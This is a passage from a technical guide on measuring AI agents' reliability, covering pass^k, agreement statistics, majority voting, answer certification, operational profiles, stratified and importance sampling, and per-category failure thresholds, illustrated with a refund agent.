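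When k is smaller than the number of runs, testers can estimate pass^k for each case and calculate a standard error from how much the estimates vary across cases, as they would for failure rates. The estimate for any one case is very rough. For example, if an agent gets a case right 90% of the time, its true pass^4 is 0.66, but estimates from eight runs have a standard deviation of 0.32. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for this variation. The formula uses the true success rate, and if testers substitute the observed rate, it gives a standard error of zero whenever all runs of a case agree, which is the same flaw the Wald interval has.

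### Customers who ask only once

For most customers, the average failure rate matters more than pass^8, because customers rarely send the same request eight times. If the refund agent handles 10,000 requests with an average failure rate of 2%, the company can expect about 200 wrong decisions, whatever the agent's pass^8 is.

Yao and colleagues repeat each task because they want an agent to treat different users with the same request consistently. Their simulated customer words the request differently in each run, so eight runs can represent eight customers with the same problem. Pass^8 is then the chance that the agent handles all eight correctly.

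The stand-in is imperfect because the eight simulated customers also share the same order, instructions and database, while real customers vary more. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined repeated runs with reworded requests and faulty tools. The agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording, and in 88.1% when Gupta paraphrased the requests and added irrelevant details or corrections. The test had only 20 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

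*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of language models, gives stronger evidence that repeating one question is a poor substitute for asking similar ones. Repeating a question hardly lowered the score of Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, which answered correctly 93.4% of the time and had a pass^4 of 91.5%. But when similar questions were grouped into families of four, with four runs per question, it got all 16 runs right in only 73.7% of families, with a margin of error of 7.3 points. The figure would have been about 70% (0.915⁴) if its failures had been unrelated to family, so reliable answers to one question were weak evidence of reliable answers to the rest of its family.

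### A perfect score on 50 tasks

Suppose an agent passes all eight runs on each of 50 tasks, the number in τ-bench's airline test. Its estimated pass^8 is 100%, but the 95% upper bound on its average failure rate is 5.8%, the same as if it had run each task once and passed every time.

| Agent | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Fails 1% of the time on every task | 2% |
| Always fails on 1% of tasks | 61% |
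| Always fails on 5% of tasks | 8% |

The perfect score is good evidence that the agent doesn't fail at random 1% of the time, but the test can easily miss requests that the agent consistently fails. To show with 95% confidence that the agent would handle at least 99% of requests correctly eight times out of eight, the company would need to run 299 different cases eight times each, for a total of 2,392 runs, without a failure.

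## Measuring whether an agent agrees with itself

To calculate pass^k, testers have to know the right answer to every case, and often nobody does. A company may let the agent judge whether a customer whose parcel came two days late deserves a partial refund. Insurance staff may disagree about a claim, and recruiters about an applicant. Testers can still run the same request several times and see whether the decision changes. Consistency also matters for fairness. If an agent invites a job applicant to an interview in three runs out of five, the outcome depends partly on luck, whatever the applicant deserved.

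### Measures of agreement

Suppose the refund agent handles five requests five times each.

| Request | Approve | Refuse | Ask an employee | Share of commonest decision | Pairs of runs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Damaged box | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| Changed mind | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Worn shoes | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| No receipt | 1 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 30% |
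| Average | | | | 80% | 66% |

The share of runs that give the most common decision is easy to explain, but it is too high when there are few runs. If testers ran each case five times, an agent that tossed a coin between two decisions would give the most common decision for a case in 69% of its runs on average.

Pairwise agreement is the probability that two runs of the same case give the same decision. If the agent's true decision shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals p₁² + p₂² + … For the damaged box, the observed shares give 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, which is too high because it also pairs each run with itself. Counting only pairs of different runs gives an estimate that is right on average. Six of those ten pairs agree, or 60%.

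A stricter measure is the share of cases on which all runs agree, here two of five, or 40%. This share depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives its usual decision 99% of the time on every case, all runs will agree on about 95% of cases with five runs, but on only about 82% with 20.

Some agreement would occur even if the decisions had nothing to do with the requests. Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971 to compare the judgments of several raters, corrects for this:

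κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate chance agreement, we square each decision's share of the whole table and add the squares. The agent approved 13 times out of 25, refused 11 times and asked an employee once, which gives 0.52² + 0.44² + 0.04², or 0.466. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.466)/(1 − 0.466), or 0.36. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

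Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but calculates chance agreement by pairing each decision in the table with every other one, which gives 0.39. With more data, the two measures give nearly the same value. Alpha can also handle missing runs and numerical decisions, so testers can count a $1 difference between two refunds as a smaller disagreement than a $100 difference.

### When nearly every decision is the same

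Kappa can be close to zero for an agent that almost always agrees with itself. Suppose two agents each decide 100 requests five times. Both are unanimous on 95 requests, and on each of the other five, one run differs from the other four. One agent approves nearly everything, and the other approves about half.

| | Approves nearly everything | Approves about half |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs that agree | 98% | 98% |
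| Agreement expected by chance | 98% | 50% |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.01 | 0.96 |

Both agents are equally likely to give a customer a different decision on a second try, so kappa is a poor measure of that risk. If every decision were the same, kappa would be undefined, because its formula would divide zero by zero.

The low value does reflect the fact that the first agent's five refusals fell on five different requests, so nothing suggests that it refuses for a reason. With two possible decisions and many cases, kappa estimates the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between cases. When almost all decisions are the same, that share is a poor guide to how many customers are affected. Testers should therefore report pairwise agreement and the share of each decision, and include kappa only as a supplement.

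### The same answer in different words

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0. They measured the total agreement rate, which is the share of questions on which all N runs match. They calculated it once for outputs that match character for character and once for outputs that match only in the final answer.

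GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but the same text on only 46%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer on 50% of questions and the same text on none. GPT-4o is old, but the distinction between matching answers and matching text still applies, because a program that reads the agent's output may fail when the format changes, even if a customer doesn't mind the different wording.

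Agreement tended to be lower when outputs were longer. Atil and colleagues suggest that companies could limit output length to make models more stable, but their correlation doesn't show that this would work, because harder questions may cause both long answers and disagreement.

### Steps and resources

Two runs can also reach the same decision by different steps or at different cost. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measure these separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

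Their outcome score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score is pairwise agreement, including each run paired with itself, rescaled so that an even split scores zero. It compares whether runs succeeded, not which decisions they made, so it needs an answer key. It is also somewhat high with so few runs, since an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

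Two scores compare the steps. One uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two runs use each type of action equally often, and subtracts it from 1. The other looks at the order:

order score = 1 − (changes needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

If one run looks up the purchase, checks the policy and pays, and another checks the policy before looking up the purchase, both use the same actions and get a full score for action types. But turning one sequence into the other means substituting two of the three steps, so the order score is 0.33.

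For resources such as money, time and tool calls, the score is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If the standard deviation is half the mean for each resource, the score is 0.61.

An agent can also vary within a step by giving the same tool different inputs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents were more consistent in their choice and order of tools (0.87) than in the inputs they gave those tools (0.69). Set-ups with a stable order succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for unstable ones. The paper calls variation in the inputs benign because it was not significantly related to success. That may be true for the wording of a search, but variation can matter in a payment tool's inputs, which include the amount and the recipient.

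### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. The consistency score averages the scores for outcomes, steps and resources. Overall reliability is the average of consistency and two other scores, which measure how well an agent predicts its own success and how well it handles faults and rewording.

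Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results, with pages for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench and a leaderboard for GAIA.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome score | Order score | Resource score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
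| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Across all 15 models, average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, especially on GAIA. The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

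The outcome formula explains part of the pattern. An agent that fails every task scores 1, so as an agent improves, its score falls when it starts to solve tasks some of the time and rises again only as it comes to solve them every time. This may also help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The low GAIA scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are better evidence of a real problem, since both models often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others.

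The study's older outcome scores came from a mistaken formula. *New Paper*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the first version, reported scores of 30% to 75%. The formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, so it measured the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

### Objections to the scores

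An agent loses points for reaching the right result by varied routes, since Princeton's *Methodology* describes comparing steps only between successful runs. Rabanser and colleagues reply that a fixed route makes an agent easier to audit, but they accept that varied routes can help it get around obstacles, and they let users leave the step scores out. Leaving them out changes GPT-5.5's consistency score by less than 0.01 on either benchmark. For the refund agent, the order of two database lookups hardly matters, but skipping the identity check does, and a direct test for a skipped check would be more useful than a similarity score.

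A reviewer of the first version on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objected to weighting the parts equally, arguing that a bank would care far more about harmful errors than about costs that vary. The reviewer also asked whether related scores count the same strength twice. The final version calls the weights subjective and advises users to look at the separate scores.

Rabanser and colleagues also think that high accuracy could make consistency unimportant, but that agents doing high-stakes work alone would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for this to happen. They concede that progress in reliability, though slower than in accuracy, is not necessarily slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years, but the researchers expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

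### Reliably wrong

An agent can agree with itself and still be wrong. In Atil and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer all ten times on 89% of the college mathematics questions, but that answer was right on only 34% of the questions and wrong on 55%. GPT-4o agreed with itself on only 50% of the questions, yet its typical accuracy was 69%, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions across the ten runs on a question, 82% to 87% of its answers were right, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, 41% to 65% were right. Much of this gap arises because hard questions cause both errors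 and disagreement. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship was weaker for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent of the four models, and 61% of its errors came on questions where it behaved consistently. For Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent, the share was 25%. A company that sent only inconsistent cases to employees would therefore miss most of Claude's errors.

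### Majority voting

A company can run the agent several times on a request and take the most common decision. If the agent chooses correctly between two decisions with fixed probability q, the majority decision from three independent runs is correct with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

| Correct in one run | Majority of three correct | Majority of nine correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
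| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes a wrong decision more likely on cases that the agent usually gets wrong. Decisions become more repeatable in both situations, so a company that mainly wants identical requests treated alike may gain from voting even if accuracy stays the same.

Mehta found little gain in accuracy from voting. The last two columns of this table show what happens if the agent answers only when three runs agree.

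| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Questions on which all three agree | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 55.2% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 64.7% | 73.4% |

According to Mehta, voting raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points in earlier work on models that answer without tools. It helps agents less because an early wrong step, such as opening the wrong document, tends to lead run after run to the same wrong answer.

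Answering only when the runs agree worked better for three of the four models. Under this rule, GPT-5 would answer about 55 of 100 questions, get six or seven of those wrong, and leave the other 45 to people. A single run would answer all 100 and get about 20 wrong. The 12% error rate on unanimous answers is still far above the refund company's 1% target.

Mehta puts the cost of three runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per question, but for a complex agent that costs $5 to $15 a run, three runs would cost $15 to $45 per decision. The runs must also stop before they act, or the customer could receive three refunds. Each run can propose a decision, and the company can then carry out only the winning one.

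### Certifying the commonest answer

A two-to-one vote is weak evidence of what the agent usually decides. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that keeps sampling until it can certify that a chosen answer is the agent's single most common one. The chance of a false certificate is at most 5%, or another limit the user sets, even if the user checks after every run.

The company first names the answer to test, such as "approve". It may take this answer from a trial run if it excludes that run from the test. The method then combines three calculations, each with a third of the permitted error.

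1. A bet compares the chosen answer with its closest rival. For example, the money might grow by half each time the chosen answer appears and fall by half each time the rival does. For a 5% error limit, the bet has to turn $1 into $60.
2. A confidence sequence gives a lower limit for the probability of the chosen answer.
3. Another formula gives an upper limit for the probability of any answer that has not appeared yet. After t runs, it is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most 0.05/3. After 12 runs, this is still about 35%.

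The method issues a certificate when the bet has succeeded and the lower limit for the chosen answer is above the upper limit for unseen answers. If no rival answer has appeared, only the second condition applies.

Ota and colleagues give emergency-room triage as an example, because the urgency score a model assigns would determine how long a patient waits. On a set of emergency-room cases, the method certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's most common answers, after about 12 runs on average. When the researchers chose the second most common answer as the target, the rate of false certificates was at most 5.2% for one combination of model and test set, and at most 1.2% for all the others.

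The certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct. A model that usually rates a heart attack as non-urgent could be certified as quickly as one that usually rates it correctly. Certification can also take many runs when answers vary. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, the cases certified within 512 runs needed about 234 on average. Halving the lead of the most common answer can require about four times as many runs. The refund company could set a limit of 20 runs and send any request still uncertified to an employee.

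## Weighting test results to match real use

Most of the scores described so far weight every test case equally, whether customers send that kind of request every minute or once a year. Suppose the refund company sorts its requests into three kinds, one of which is split payments, meaning orders paid partly with a gift card and partly with a bank card.

| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
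|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18 points |
| Damaged goods | 9% | 2% | 0.18 points |
| Split payments | 1% | 20% | 0.20 points |

The agent's failure rate in production is the sum of the last column, 0.56%, which meets the 1% target. But a test suite with equal numbers of each kind would give an average of 7.4%, and the company would reject the agent. A suite with only ordinary returns would give 0.2%.

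*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) finds that several well-known benchmarks average over subjects or tasks without accounting for how often people need each one. It proposes that developers also publish scores weighted by use.

Running equal numbers of tests on each type of task can still make sense when testers are looking for faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes finding faults from estimating how often a system will fail in use. It cites a classic study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

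### Building an operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each kind of task occurs in real use. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories made the idea a standard part of software testing. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends using the profile to guide both development and testing. In a later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of a call-forwarding service with 500 test cases, 85 of which went to fax calls because they made up 17% of its use.

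The refund company could build its profile from the records of requests that employees have handled.

1. List everything that can start a task. A slide from Musa's lectures, *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), names users, external systems and the system itself. A refund might start with a customer's message or with a warehouse scanner that registers a returned parcel.
2. Divide the tasks into strata, which are groups that testers sample and estimate separately. The company has to use features it knows before the agent starts work, such as the payment method. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, grouped chemicals by how many official hazard statements each had, which was part of the answer their agents had to find. They point out that a company couldn't sort its usage log this way.
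3. Count how often each stratum occurs, over a period long enough to include seasonal changes such as returns after Christmas.
4. Draw test cases at random from the records in each stratum.

Musa's method assigns equal probability to the variants within each operation. This is risky for an agent because changing only the format of a prompt can change a language model's accuracy. In an experiment that Zhao cites, accuracy changed by up to 76 percentage points. Sampling real requests at random keeps such variations in their natural proportions.

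The profile is also an estimate. If 20 of 2,000 recorded requests involve split payments, the 95% Wilson interval for their share runs from 0.6% to 1.5%. The agent's overall failure rate could then be from 0.49% to 0.67%, even if the company knew each stratum's failure rate exactly.

### Dividing the tests between strata

Let wₕ be the share of real requests in stratum h, nₕ the number of tests there, and p̂ₕ the observed failure rate. The stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

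p̂ = Σ wₕ · p̂ₕ

If each test uses a different, randomly drawn case, its variance is

variance = Σ wₕ² · pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

The estimate is right on average however the testers divide their tests, as long as every stratum gets some. The division affects only its precision. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of tests as it has of real requests. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimizes the variance for a fixed number of tests n:

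nₕ = n · wₕSₕ / Σ wⱼSⱼ, where Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

Sₕ is the standard deviation of a single result in stratum h, so a stratum gets more tests if it is common or if its results vary a lot. If some cases cost more to run, the testers divide each wₕSₕ by the square root of the cost per test. A stratum whose cases cost four times as much then gets half as many tests, relative to the others, as it would if all cases cost the same.

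| How 1,000 tests are divided | Ordinary | Damaged | Split | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all requests | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 0.24 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.23 points |
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.23 points |
| Neyman | 708 | 222 | 70 | 0.18 points |

A company using proportional allocation would need about 1,600 tests to match the precision that Neyman allocation gives with 1,000. After weighting, the equal suite is as precise as the proportional one, although its unweighted results were very misleading.

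The gain can be smaller in practice than in the refund example, where Neyman allocation reduces the error to 58%. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to predict where a larger model's results on exam questions would vary. The method's mean squared error was 84% of that from uniform random sampling, compared with 91% for proportional allocation.

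Neyman allocation also requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. *TS-Neyman* (2026) deals with this by estimating the variances during sampling. A simpler approach is to run a pilot, but a pilot of 100 ordinary returns has an 82% chance of containing no failures. Sₕ would then appear to be zero, and the formula would assign no more tests to ordinary returns, which are 90% of the agent's work.

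*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a similar mistake. An automatic judge gave one group of answers nearly perfect scores, so the allocation rule cut human ratings for that group from 25 to 5. People approved only 77% of those answers, and the group still contributed a lot of uncertainty. Setting a minimum number of tests for each stratum limits the damage from such errors.

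### Reweighting an existing suite

Testers can also apply the weights to results they already have. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and if both testers weighted their results by that ratio, they would each get 90.7%.

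Each result's weight is its stratum's share of real use divided by that stratum's share of the suite. In the equal suite, the weights are 2.7 (0.90/0.333) for ordinary returns, 0.27 for damaged goods and 0.03 for split payments. Reweighting cannot make up for a stratum that has no cases in the suite. It also changes the margin of error, and Wiesbrock warns that testers must recalculate their significance levels.

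Wiesbrock's September 2026 report is mainly about describing complicated environments, using the example of a system that detects obstacles for driverless trains. It starts with a structured list of everything the train may meet, such as types of track, signals and weather. Modelers state how common each feature is and how features depend on one another, and software calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

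The refund company could use the same approach to distinguish four payment methods, five reasons for a refund, six languages and three price ranges. These make 360 combinations, too many to estimate separately from a short log. The company would instead estimate 18 shares, one for each payment method, reason, language and price range, and add the important dependencies, such as gift cards being more common in January.

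Wiesbrock recommends dividing strata until the agent is about equally likely to fail on every case within a stratum, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically. According to the report, even rough models did better in earlier experiments than test suites that cover combinations of features without regard to how often they occur. The new method has been used only on an exploratory basis in a railway project, and a detailed trial and comparison with conventional testing are still to come.

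### Importance sampling

Testers who want to find faults and estimate the failure rate with the same tests can deliberately choose more of the difficult cases. They draw stratum h with probability qₕ instead of wₕ and give each failure the weight wₕ/qₕ:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ over failed tests (wₕ/qₕ)

The weights cancel the uneven selection because the average weighted result per test is Σ qₕ · (wₕ/qₕ) · pₕ = Σ wₕpₕ, the failure rate in real use. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces this kind of estimate to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

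The method can give very inaccurate results if testers neglect a common stratum, for example by devoting 70% of 1,000 tests to split payments because those fail most often.

| Kind of request | Share of tests | Weight | Expected failures | Effect of one failure on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 10% | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 points |
| Damaged goods | 20% | 0.45 | 4 | 0.045 points |
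| Split payments | 70% | 0.014 | 140 | 0.0014 points |

The chance that no ordinary return fails is 82%, and the estimate is then about 0.38%. If one fails, the estimate rises to about 1.28%. The suite produces more than 140 failures, yet whether the agent appears to meet its 1% target depends on a single test. The standard error is 0.41 percentage points, larger than a plain random sample would give. Testers can prevent this by setting a maximum weight before they start.

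### An upper bound on the weighted rate

If no test fails in a stratum, p̂ₕ is zero and so is that stratum's estimated variance. As with the Wald interval, this can hide real risk. Under proportional allocation, the company tests only ten split payments, and an agent that fails on 20% of split payments in general has an 11% chance of passing all ten.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) assigns a stratum a failure rate of 1/(2 + t), instead of zero, after t tests without a failure. Ten such tests give a rate of 8.3%, which adds 0.083 percentage points to the overall rate if the stratum makes up 1% of real use. The estimate is a posterior mean under a uniform prior, so the true rate may well be higher.

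When no test fails in any stratum, a short calculation gives an upper bound. The chance of such a result is at most exp(−Σ nₕpₕ), so for the chance to be 5% or more, Σ nₕpₕ can be no more than about 3. The overall failure rate is Σ (wₕ/nₕ) · nₕpₕ, which therefore cannot exceed

upper bound = 3 × the largest value of wₕ/nₕ

With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.30% for the proportional suite, 0.38% for Neyman allocation, 0.81% for the equal suite and 2.7% for the suite made up mostly of split payments. Neyman allocation gives the best estimate of the failure rate, but proportional allocation is better for a zero-failure test.

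If there are failures, the company can calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound for each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's share and add the results. To keep the total error at 5%, it has to calculate each of the three bounds with an error of 1.67%. Two failures in each stratum of the proportional suite give a combined bound of 2.1%. If the company had instead drawn 1,000 requests at random from its records and six had failed, the ordinary bound would be 1.18%. The combined bound is higher because it puts the failure rates of all three strata at their upper limits at once.

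### One pooled test or a separate result for each stratum

The loss of efficiency from using separate bounds can be much larger when there are many strata. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, September 2026) compares the two approaches for anytime-valid tests. It uses two language models' stored answers to exam questions in 57 subjects to find how many questions are needed to show which model is better under a chosen weighting of the subjects.

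The pooled design drew subjects in proportion to their weights and kept one confidence sequence for the overall difference. It needed 305 questions in a typical trial. The stratified design kept a separate confidence sequence for each subject and combined them. Its best version needed 23,985 to 30,385 questions, depending on the weighting.

This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of stratifying. Hait deliberately combined the 57 results in a conservative way and did not test a sharper method that other researchers published in 2024. The two models also differed by about ten percentage points, so we can't infer from the counts how many tests it would take to show that a failure rate is below 1%.

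The design that needs more questions gives results that remain valid for each subject and for any weighting chosen later, whereas the pooled result applies to one weighting. As a compromise, testers who can name a few plausible weightings in advance can test only those. In a one-sided version of the test, proving that one model was better took about 185 to 205 questions under a single weighting and 285 under three weightings together.

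The refund company could draw its approval tests at random from the records, base the decision on one pooled bound, and note the stratum of each test. If the mix of requests changes later, it can reweight the recorded results, but it will need a wider margin of error.

### If the profile is wrong

All these methods depend on the profile, and a company that has not launched its agent can only guess what the profile will be. The records describe customers who dealt with employees. Customers may request more refunds or write differently once refunds take seconds. If split payments rise from 1% of requests to just over 3.2%, and ordinary returns fall by the same amount, the agent misses its 1% target.

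Musa replies that software companies usually have more data on use than their testers realize, and that a profile with errors is far better than none. That is a convincing reason to make a profile, but it doesn't justify an approval that depends on small differences in the shares. The company can check its guess in several ways.

In shadow operation, the agent receives copies of real requests and proposes decisions, while employees still make the actual decisions. Testers can measure the agent's failure rate on current requests without risk to customers, but they cannot observe how customers respond to the agent, because customers never see its messages. A conversation also becomes unrealistic once the agent asks a question the employee didn't ask.

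A staged release shows how customers behave with the agent. The company might give the agent 1% of requests, then 10%, then all of them. The company should choose the requests at random, since customers who volunteer to try an agent may be unusual. With 10,000 requests a month, the first stage takes three months to produce 299 cases, and some customers will receive wrong decisions. Changes in behavior that depend on many people knowing about the agent, such as customers following social media advice on how to get a refund, may appear only after the full release.

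After release, the company can have employees check a random sample of live runs, which reflects current use and needs no weights. Relying on complaints instead would miss some failures, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. If employees check 300 runs a month and find 20 failures in a year, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.81%, assuming the checks are accurate and neither the agent nor its use has changed. Since 300 runs contain only about three split payments, the company can check a larger share of those and correct for the oversampling with the weights used in importance sampling.

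Software can also monitor the mix of requests, which takes much less work than judging decisions because it only has to read the payment method. With 10,000 requests a month, a rise in split payments from 100 to 300 would be easy to see. *Collective Risk Minimization* recalculates its risk limit when the monitored profile changes and adds tests if necessary. This works only if the new requests fit the old strata and are no harder than earlier ones.

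Before launch, the company can calculate the failure rate for a range of profiles instead of one. The worst case always lies at an extreme of the range, because the overall rate is a weighted average. If damaged goods could make up to 15% of requests and split payments up to 5%, the overall rate could reach 1.46% with the failure rates in the example. Sending all split payments to employees would cut the worst case to about 0.5%. In a real calculation, the company would use the upper bound on each stratum's failure rate instead of the exact rate.

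Tunctürk and colleagues applied a range of profiles to a system in which three language models vote on the hazards of a chemical. When they let the share of simple cases vary from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%, the interval for the system's failure rate widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from limited testing of the models. The study used only nine chemicals and an assumed profile, so the share of uncertainty that comes from testing could be very different for another system.

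None of these checks gives a failure rate under attack, because attackers choose the requests most likely to make the agent fail. A bound that covers every possible profile must be at least the failure rate in the worst stratum, here 20%, and an attacker may find a request that makes the agent fail every time. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates reliability from security for this reason, and Zhao says security needs its own threat analysis.

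The company therefore needs separate tests in which people try to trick the agent, and safeguards such as a limit on repeated refunds. If someone found a request that always produced an undeserved refund and sent it 1,000 times in a month with 10,000 normal requests, the failure rate would rise from 0.56% to 9.6%.

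## Separate thresholds for each category of task

The refund agent had an overall failure rate of 0.56% but failed on 20% of split payments. Its good record on ordinary returns doesn't help customers who pay partly with a gift card. Approvers can set a maximum failure rate for each category so that a low average doesn't hide a category with frequent failures.

Separate limits also make approval less dependent on the operational profile. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the category rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. An agent that fails less than 1% of the time in every category therefore fails less than 1% of the time overall, whatever the mix of categories.

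### The cost of ten limits

Suppose the company divides its requests into ten categories and wants to show that each has a failure rate below 1%. With no failures allowed, it needs 299 tests per category, or 2,990 in all. If split payments make up 1% of 10,000 monthly requests, collecting 299 real ones takes three months.

Separate thresholds also make good agents much less likely to pass. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% in every category passes one set of 299 tests 74% of the time, but passes all ten sets only 5% of the time. To have a 74% chance of passing all ten, it would need a failure rate of 0.01% in every category, a hundredth of the limit.

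### If every category must pass

If the company approves the agent only when all ten categories pass, it doesn't need a stricter confidence level for each category than it would use for a single test. Statisticians call this kind of combined test an intersection-union test.

1. Suppose the agent misses the limit in at least one category, for example split payments.
2. The company can approve the agent only if split payments pass, so the chance of approval is no higher than the chance that split payments pass.
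3. That chance is at most 5%.

The argument works for any number of categories, even if their results are related. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) applied it to products such as upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colorfastness and fire resistance. The risk of false approval is highest when one property just misses its standard and the others are very good. If two of the refund agent's categories have failure rates of 1%, the chance that both pass is only about 0.25%.

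Drug regulators use the same rule. According to FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a migraine drug may have to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The trial needs no correction for multiple testing, but it has less power. If an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

Some statisticians would recover the lost power by relaxing each test, an option that *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions with approval. The FDA does not allow this, because every effect it requires is critical. For the refund agent, requiring only 30 clean tests per category would turn the separate tests back into a test of the average failure rate. An agent that fails 1% of the time in all ten categories would pass 5% of the time, while one that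 fails on 5% of split payments and never fails elsewhere would pass 21% of the time.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends leaving each test's significance level unchanged and raising its power. A good agent needs about a 98% chance of passing each of the ten categories to have an 80% chance of passing them all.

### Publishing a bound for each category

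Under the approval rule, the company makes a claim only when all ten categories pass. It may instead want to publish an upper bound for every category, whatever the results, and say that all ten are correct. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low and the results are independent, the chance that at least one is too low is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of bounds. The chance that at least one of ten errors occurs is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so ten bounds with an error of 0.5% each have a combined error of at most 5%. A bound of 1% then takes

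n ≥ ln(0.005) / ln(0.99) = 527.2

or 528 clean tests per category and 5,280 in total. With 299 clean tests, the corrected bound is 1.8%. Assuming independence would save only three tests per category.

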